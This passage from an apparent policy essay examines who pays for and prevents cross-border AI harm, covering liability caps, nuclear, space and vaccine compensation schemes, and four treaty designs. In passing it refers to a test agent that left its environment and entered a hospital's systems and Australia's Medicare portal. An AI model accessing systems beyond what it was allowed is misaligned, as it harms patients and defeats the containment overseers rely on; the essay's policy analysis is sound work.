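A court order to isolate tests would do more for foreigners, because an agent that stays in its test cannot enter a hospital's computer systems in any country. The Californian complaint describes a danger to any computer connected to the internet, whereas the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT to protect "the citizens of this State". But even in the Californian case, foreign victims have no say in whether the state settles or what it asks for.

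In the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a family in B with no subpoena would learn even less.

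### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even victims who win in court can collect only what the developer has. A firm with $20 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm behaves as if the harm were $20 billion, because it cannot lose more than that. This corresponds to *s* = 0.2 in the earlier model of a regulator that counts only domestic losses. The table applies the same formula to the firm and adds the possibility that foreign victims never collect.

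| What the firm expects after a $100 billion disaster | Share it counts (*s*) | Safety spending, $ million a year | Expected harm worldwide, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay all of it | 1 | 149.8 | 50 |
| To pay $20 billion for certain | 0.2 | 69.3 | 250 |
| A one in two chance of paying $20 billion | 0.1 | 34.7 | 500 |
| A one in four chance of paying $20 billion | 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 |

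Limited assets alone make expected harm five times as large as it should be. If obstacles in court halve the chance of payment, that figure doubles. The model leaves out other reasons for care, such as a firm's reputation and its managers' consciences, so a real developer would take more care than it predicts.

Some developers are also much richer than this one. Global News cites a Reuters report that a share sale could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion. A company worth that much could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster but not a $10 trillion one, though its value would probably collapse once even the smaller disaster became public.

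Weil has proposed in his academic work that courts use punitive damages in smaller cases to make up for compensation that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. For example, a hundred small accidents might happen for every $100 billion disaster, of which the firm could pay only $20 billion. Adding $800 million to the damages for each small accident would recover the missing $80 billion in advance and give the firm a reason to prevent the whole harm.

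This is a clever answer to insolvency, but American courts could not easily adopt it. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual loss, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Courts would also need to know how many small accidents correspond to a disaster, which nobody knows. A family in B might not be able to get punitive damages at all, because some countries do not allow them.

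### Schemes that pay without proof of fault

Governments have faced these problems before with nuclear power, satellites and vaccines. Tran compares several of their schemes, including those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, and identifies strict liability, pooled funds and a single liable party as features that AI law might borrow. Tran does not propose a particular scheme, because states are unlikely to agree on one while they compete over AI.

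#### Nuclear operators

Two families of treaties, based on the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the operator of a nuclear plant liable regardless of fault. Victims cannot sue the reactor's designer or the company that supplied the pipes. The operator must carry insurance or similar security, and its liability may have an upper limit. Under some of the treaties, governments add public money when the operator's funds run out.

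The treaties would solve most of the hospital families' problems. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims. Victims in other member countries have the same rights as local victims, and member countries enforce the judgments.

The nuclear liability treaties protect people only in participating countries, and the compensation they guarantee is small. The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty system at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it paid nothing to British sheep farmers, whose own government compensated them. The revised Vienna Convention sets a minimum of roughly $400 million for each accident. After the Fukushima accident, the operator, whose liability was unlimited under Japanese law, paid more than 10 trillion yen with government support, well over a hundred times that minimum.

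In the model, a developer whose liability was capped at $400 million would spend nothing on safety. Nuclear reactor operators take care largely because inspectors and licensing authorities make them, so a liability treaty for AI would need safety rules alongside it.

A single liable party is also harder to identify for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor stays in one place and has one licence holder, whereas one company may train an AI model, another may adapt it and a third may give it access to the controls of a water pump. If only the first company could be held liable, the third would have less reason to be careful about granting that access.

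#### States that launch satellites

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes states pay instead of companies. A state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage it does on the ground, even if a private company owned the object. The victims' government can claim directly from the launching state, without the victims having to sue.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt, but Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6 million of this from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs from a state that could easily have paid them all. If the two governments had not settled, either could have asked for a claims commission, but its decision would have been binding only if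 both had agreed to be bound by it.

State liability would compensate victims and also change a regulator's incentives. If the United States had to pay for all the harm its developers caused abroad, it would bear the whole loss and, in the earlier model, would choose the best policy for the world. Neither insurance nor a fund would give officials such a direct reason to protect foreigners.

Investigators can usually trace a fallen satellite to whoever launched it, but a copy of an AI model has no launch record, and someone in a third country may have altered it before it did any harm. The Space Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health or loss of property, so a similar AI treaty would need a wider definition to cover stolen data.

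#### Insurance, pools and funds

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money even if the developer went bankrupt. If the firm with $20 billion had to buy another $30 billion of cover, victims of the $100 billion disaster could collect half their losses. The effect on safety would depend on how the premium was set. If it fell exactly in line with the risk, the firm would spend $115 million a year on safety, and expected harm would fall from $250 million to $100 million. If every developer paid the same premium, the extra cover would give the firm no further reason to take care.

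Insurers can price car insurance accurately because they have data on millions of accidents, most of which happen independently. They have no such record for AI disasters, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from many countries in the same week. Tran reports that large insurers are piloting policies that cover false statements by chatbots, where the victim and the loss are easy to identify. These pilots are encouraging for ordinary claims, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would insure a developer against a $100 billion loss.

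AI firms could also share liability, as American reactor owners do. If an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers, every owner of a large reactor pays up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This gives owners a reason to watch each other, and the industry runs its own inspections. A pool of AI firms would have fewer members, and those firms guard their secrets from one another. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model from a country outside the pool would pay nothing.

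A fund financed by developers could avoid most arguments about fault and jurisdiction. COVAX, the programme that supplied Covid vaccines to poorer countries, had a scheme of this kind that paid people in up to 92 countries for serious injuries without proof of fault. It raised money from a small charge on each dose. An AI fund could pay the families in the hospital case once they had shown that an agent caused the deaths, and the developers could argue afterwards about who should reimburse the fund.

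Tran doubts that taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks, since AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does. A charge on developers avoids that objection, but it raises money slowly. A one per cent charge on a hypothetical $200 billion in annual revenue would raise $2 billion a year. That would pay for many small accidents, but it would take fifty years to cover a single $100 billion disaster.

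| Scheme | Who pays | Must victims prove fault? | What fails to transfer to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties | The operator and its insurer, then sometimes states | No | One fixed site and one licence holder |
| Space convention | The launching state | Not for damage on the ground | An object that investigators can trace to its launch |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | Depends on the liability rule | A record of many independent losses |
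| Shared liability | The responsible firm, then every member | Depends on the liability rule | Many members under one country's law |
| No-fault fund | All contributors | No | A small known risk for each dose |

Money can replace a lost income, rebuild a hospital's network or pay for a survivor's care, so these schemes would be worth having for most of the harms that AI has caused so far. Money cannot compensate the twelve patients, though it may help their families. After an engineered pandemic, many of the families would be dead too, and the courts and insurers might be unable to work. After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim. A developer can owe those victims only precautions taken before the harm occurs.

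## Common duties by agreement between states

Courts and funds act after the harm, and an affected country often cannot make a foreign developer prevent it. The developer's home state can, so an agreement committing home states to protect people abroad would solve much of the problem if they signed it.

### The right to set the duty

People endangered by a foreign AI system have a good claim to protection, but that claim doesn't entitle their government to give orders to whoever runs the system. Someone whose neighbour keeps petrol in his garage can demand that he store it safely and ask the council to make him, but can't take over the garage. Countries have no higher authority that can impose rules on them in this way, apart from rare cases such as the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540.

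Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. This respects the independence of a developer's home state, but it also lets that state refuse to be bound by rules against risks that originate there. States can also consent under pressure. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no such rule for economic pressure, which some proposals for AI rely on.

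Democratic theorists start with people rather than states. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines the principle as the view that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Working out whom a decision affects is difficult. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin argued that this depends on what people end up deciding, so nobody can use the actual effects to draw up the list of voters beforehand. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

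Moonshot, a Beijing company, had to choose whether to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Publishing them might expose a hospital in Peru to attack, and withholding them might deprive a university in Lagos of a free model. On Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle, nearly everyone alive had a claim to a say in that choice. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts his reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then cannot do its original job of settling who should decide things together. The critique also doubts that a right based on interests would give everyone an equal say. For example, a patient on a ventilator has more at stake in the release than somebody who wants help with emails.

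The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone who must obey a law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct it sympathetically but find problems even in its best version. For AI, the principle counts against affected states legislating alone. If Australia binds a laboratory in California, the staff there must obey a parliament they cannot vote for. A company that sells to Australians has accepted this as a condition of doing business, but one that sells nothing there has not.

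The all-affected principle protects people affected by a safety rule as well as people exposed to the harm. An Australian order against publishing a model would affect the university in Lagos, which Australia would not have consulted. The principle is therefore a better argument for writing rules jointly than for letting those exposed to the harm write them alone. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* treats it in roughly this way, as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion rather than a theory of how to organise politics. For AI, inclusion could mean a seat on the body that designs the tests, or a right to submit evidence before a release. Australia has neither at present, and gaining them would not let it command a Californian laboratory.

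### What poorer countries ask for

Most countries have had little part in writing the existing rules. According to a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, cites this figure.

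Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries' exclusion from rule-making and their lack of resources reinforce each other. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Countries that cannot build models adopt ones designed for other places, and the countries that build them also dominate talks on standards. Okolo and Raji report critics' objection that EU-style rules may not suit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, add that developers in those countries often lack the resources to comply with the EU's AI Act. Ullah and Sohail still want a binding treaty that poorer countries help to write.

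Such a treaty might have different priorities. The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI lists bias and unemployment among its risks, as a European text would, but gives much more weight to electronic waste, the water that data centres use, and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity.

The objection that rules are imposed on poorer countries is stronger against some duties than others. A rule that OpenAI must isolate its test agents places almost no burden on Kenyans, whoever wrote it. A rule against publishing capable models would deprive Kenyan programmers of those models, and a ban on trade with countries that lack approved AI laws could put people who have never trained a model out of work. Poorer countries' consent matters most for the last two kinds of rule.

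Countries without the technology also claim access to it. Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject any binding regime if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He proposes helping countries adapt open models to their own languages and health services, sharing computing centres within regions, and funding open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities built. He also warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never properly delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

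Free open models and strict safety duties can conflict. Stauffacher avoids this by applying the duties only to the most powerful systems. The conflict returns once an open model that is useful to a clinic is also powerful enough to be covered, which may happen soon if open models stay only months behind closed ones. A treaty would have to specify which commitment takes priority. Offering the clinic an API instead would keep the safeguards, but it would also let a foreign government cut off the clinic's access, as the American order of June 2026 did to Anthropic's customers.

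I think states bound by these duties have a stronger claim to help set the terms than to receive computing power, and a say in the terms is also cheaper to provide. Ryan wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He notes that Dario Amodei's June 2026 plan for a coalition of democracies mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) also treats participation in governance as a problem alongside access to the technology. A seat is of little use to a government that cannot afford to send an expert, so Stauffacher would have donors pay for delegations too.

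### Four designs for an agreement

The main proposals differ in how much they ask of states.

| Design | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Member states, which must regulate their developers | Membership; in one version, training above 10^24 operations needs a licence | A new international organisation | Loss of the certificate, then trade restrictions |
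| Conditional safety treaty | Member states, including the United States and China | Training above a computing threshold | AI safety institutes, private auditors and perhaps inspectors | The state must pause the model; no stated penalty if it refuses |
| Narrow binding core | States, for their most powerful systems | 10^26 to 10^27 operations plus exceptional abilities | A UN panel reviews the threshold; no named inspector | Not stated |
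| Incident notices | Governments and their safety institutes | AI harm that crosses a border | Not stated | Not stated |

#### Certifying countries

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, summarises a 2023 report that recommends an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each country's laws meet an agreed standard and whether its government enforces them. Existing bodies do something similar for aviation, shipping and money laundering. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), they monitor whether countries have adopted the recommended rules and, in some cases, whether those countries enforce them.

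Members would use trade to press other countries to join. They would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. According to the abstract of the full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, both bans could be conditions of certification. A member that kept trading with an outsider would then risk losing its own certificate, so members would be less tempted to leave the sanctions to others.

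The scheme works indirectly on a developer whose home state does not join the agreement. Suppose a company in country A plans to publish a model that can attack hospital networks.

1. The members pass laws that require tests before release, and the organisation certifies them.
2. Country A passes no such law and gets no certificate. Its developer has broken no rule, because certification puts no duty on companies outside the scheme.
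3. The members stop importing goods that contain A's AI. The ban hurts A's carmakers as well as the developer.
4. The members stop selling chips to A, so the developer's next model costs more to train.
5. A's government compares these losses with what it gains by staying out. If it decides to join, it must pass the law, and only then does the developer have a duty to test.

Whether A joins depends on how much of its trade involves AI. In an invented example, A exports $300 billion of goods a year to the members and loses 20 cents for each dollar of exports it gives up. Staying outside is worth $20 billion a year to A. If AI is in a tenth of those exports, the import ban costs A $6 billion a year, so it stays out. The ban costs A more than it gains by staying out only if AI is in more than a third of those exports. At that level, if the members lose 10 cents for each dollar of goods they give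 up, the ban costs them $10 billion a year.

The pressure therefore grows as AI spreads through the economy, which may happen after the most dangerous decisions have been made. Meanwhile the developer can publish its model. The members can forbid their own companies to build products on it, but criminals will still download it. A might also challenge the import ban under world trade law, which generally forbids discrimination between countries. That law has exceptions for protecting life and for national security, but no one can be sure they would cover a ban this broad.

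Trager and colleagues would start with a few major states and use trade to attract the rest. Poor countries with no leading developers could suffer if certification required a large regulator, so the organisation should give them a simpler test. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also recommends helping countries to meet the standards. The certification scheme excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence use, so it would not protect anyone from accidents involving them.

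#### A treaty that could pause a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and then proposes a conditional agreement, under which development above a computing threshold could continue only while the risk stayed acceptable. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's home state would have to make it pause.

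Only this one of the four designs gives outside experts power over a particular model before anything has gone wrong. It would also cover military systems and even an international research laboratory.

The weak point of an agreed pause is the judgement that triggers it. Scholefield and colleagues note that UK AISI has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The proposals they review also disagree about who should have to prove what. Some would require governments to have convincing evidence of danger, such as a randomised trial in which beginners build a weapon with a model's help. Others would require the developer to show that the model is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. This choice would decide many cases, because neither governments nor developers can prove much about a new model.

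The institutes might also disagree with each other. The home state's institute may be the only one with close access to a model, so an Indian institute might have to accept an American finding that an American model is safe. This would require a lot of trust when the dispute is about whether the home state takes foreigners' safety seriously. Mixed teams of testers would help if the home state gave them clearance.

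#### A narrow binding core

Stauffacher's July 2026 proposal models international AI rules on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for the few banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. Under his proposal, a binding agreement would cover loss of control over the most advanced AI systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on things like test methods and reporting formats, and would decide everything else themselves.

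The agreement would apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also had abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Regulators similarly combine measurements with judgement to choose the most important banks. Because the rules would depend on what a system can do, they would treat American and Chinese models alike, and Stauffacher thinks this makes it possible for rivals to negotiate them.

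The comparison with banking is helpful, but it supports a weaker arrangement than he proposes. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, cannot make law. Its members promise to adopt the standards at home, and they have a strong motive to do so because a failing bank usually hurts its own country first. A state may not have that motive when a product made by one of its developers endangers hospitals abroad.

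Even the short list of risks is not fully settled. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that draws on the same research group's report as Stauffacher, includes mass persuasion but does not list military harm separately. American negotiators might well see a rule about persuasion as censorship. The core would also leave out nearly all the cross-border harm seen so far. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal did nothing close to catastrophic, so Australia would need another agreement to cover incidents like that.

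#### Notice within 24 to 48 hours

The most modest proposal is in Just Security's article on the Grok episode. National AI safety institutes, including Chinese ones, would commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Governments would also sign agreements, like those behind nuclear hotlines, obliging each to respond as far as its own law allows. The agreements could set a minimum response that every signatory can manage, perhaps as little as questioning the company and reporting back.

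A government can pass on only what it knows, so the agreement also needs a domestic duty on developers to report to their government. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 72 hours of its security team recording the intrusion, and the US government had been required to tell the Australian government within 48 hours after that, the warning would have arrived 24 days sooner. A direct warning from the company would be faster, but a warning between governments would go to an office that expects it.

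Notification would do little in a case like Grok's, where governments already knew what was happening. The duty to respond might have helped there, but it binds a government only "as far as its own law allows", so a government with no suitable law would be free to do nothing.

### Where the designs could fail

Scholefield and colleagues say the conditional treaty needs both the United States and China, so by their account it fails if either refuses to join. Certification could in theory start without them, but the members would be threatening to cut off two of the world's largest economies. Chips would give the members little leverage. The United States is home to the leading chip designers and already restricts sales to China, though it allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. Because of those restrictions, China has less to fear from a threat to cut off its supply. An offer to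 lift them in exchange for joining would be more persuasive.

The other countries could still agree among themselves. Suppose Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the EU adopted one set of tests and promised to close their markets together to any developer that refused to take them. A developer would then face one set of tests instead of five and lose much more by refusing. To retaliate, Washington would have to act against all of them at once. This would work for API services and for companies that want customers in those markets, but it wouldn't stop a developer that sells nothing there.

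#### Verification

Governments can find large training runs fairly easily. Scholefield and colleagues rank ways to check on these runs from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, satellites and other remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into the chips. The devices rank last because they need more research and might require replacing or refitting hardware already in use.

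All of these mainly reveal where the computing power is and how developers use it. They would not show whether a developer had removed passwords from a test environment or warned a hospital in Perth. To check that, inspectors would have to read the developer's logs and interview staff, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it reviews safety practices at nuclear plants. Governments worried about industrial espionage will resist this, with some reason.

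#### Open weights from outside

Members of an agreement cannot recall weights published by a developer in a non-member state, so they can only prepare. A notification agreement that covered planned releases as well as past harm could give other countries more than the four days' warning they had of Kimi K3. Thirty days' notice, with access for foreign testers, would give hospitals time to repair known weaknesses without giving any country a veto. But China would have to be a member, and a developer in a country outside the agreement could still publish without warning.

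#### Thresholds that age

The proposals disagree on how much computing should count as dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found other proposals with thresholds for a first tier of regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and Stauffacher goes up to 10^27, a million times the lowest. GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the lowest threshold would cover models trained with a three-hundredth as much computing.

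Any fixed computing threshold goes out of date because developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a treaty that took four years to come into force would start with a threshold 64 times too high. Under one proposal in the review, governments would meet at least yearly to revise the threshold, and two researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Stauffacher would give the job to a UN scientific panel.

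Frequent revision raises the problem of consent again, since a state that accepted a threshold of 10^26 has not accepted one of 10^24. Shipping treaties have a workable solution. Under the main convention on safety at sea, many technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI treaty could do the same and let an individual state opt out of a change, but lose some benefit of membership if it does. However, even an up-to-date threshold would miss dangerous abilities that people add to a model after training.

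#### The cost of waiting

A universal agreement would be fairer and would leave fewer places where developers could avoid the rules, but it might take many years. Suppose countries that account for 80 per cent of the risk could agree now on rules that halve their share, while an agreement among all countries would take six years. Over the next ten years, the partial agreement would remove 40 per cent of each year's risk, which adds up to four years' worth of risk. The universal agreement would remove half of the risk for only the last four years, or two years' worth.

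The partial agreement does much better in that example, but the result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that countries with 80 per cent of the risk will join. These must include the United States and probably China, which are the hardest to persuade. The second is that risks add up, as they do for accidents caused by agents. With published weights, a single outsider can undo much of the gain. Even so, a partial agreement on containment and notification seems worth having at once, provided other countries can join later and help to revise it. Ryan objects that a closed coalition lacks legitimacy, which is a good reason to leave membership open but not to postpone the first rules.

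### Where governments stand in December 2026

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, but countries outside Europe may also join the treaty. The United States signed under President Biden, but a country is not bound by the treaty's duties until it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations.

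The convention requires its parties to make sure activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Ullah and Sohail call the convention promising but think these exemptions and its limited geographical reach weaken it.

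One clause of the convention might help countries in Australia's position because it covers testing that could interfere with human rights. That might well include a test in which an agent read patients' records. Otherwise, the convention generally excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, as the EU's AI Act does. But the duty would fall on the developer's home state, and the convention sets no computing threshold and requires no licence. Its members monitor each other mainly through reports and meetings.

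The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can bind a state or a developer. They are still the most natural place for poorer countries to press their claims, because every UN member can take part in the Dialogue. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reports one group's complaint to the organisers that rich countries' priorities continue to dominate the debate.

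#### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, agreed to a dialogue on the technology after President Xi's visit to Washington in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In matching statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

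In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said the governments were still creating the channel, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani agency Report that cites the official text. The channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

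The channel resembles the fourth design but lacks important parts. The published statements set no deadline, do not define an incident and do not require the country that receives a warning to act. They also don't mention other countries, so if an American AI agent entered an Indian company's network, the US government would have no duty under this arrangement to tell India. The two governments could easily fix that by promising to pass each warning on to any third country whose people are at risk.

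According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. An unwritten understanding may still influence generals, but other countries cannot hold either government to it.

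Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China risked little by saying this while the American position made a treaty impossible, so Xi's words are weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors.

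American domestic policy is similar. According to GCSP's commentary, the June 2026 executive order on testing models before release "pointedly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance". The commentary also finds that American, Chinese, European and Korean officials increasingly worry about the same dangers, and that South Korea's law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all set the threshold for advanced models near 10^26 operations, though the EU's threshold is ten times lower. This agreement would make a treaty easier to write, but it does not mean that any of the four has agreed to let outsiders enforce one.

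The American government joins agreements that suit its own security. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November the United States signed a declaration with nine partners, including Australia, India, Japan and Britain, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Securing model weights against theft would fit such an agreement, and would also protect people in countries that never signed. As signatories, Australia and India could ask for prompt warnings when an American AI agent enters their systems, which would require much less of Washington than a treaty with inspectors.
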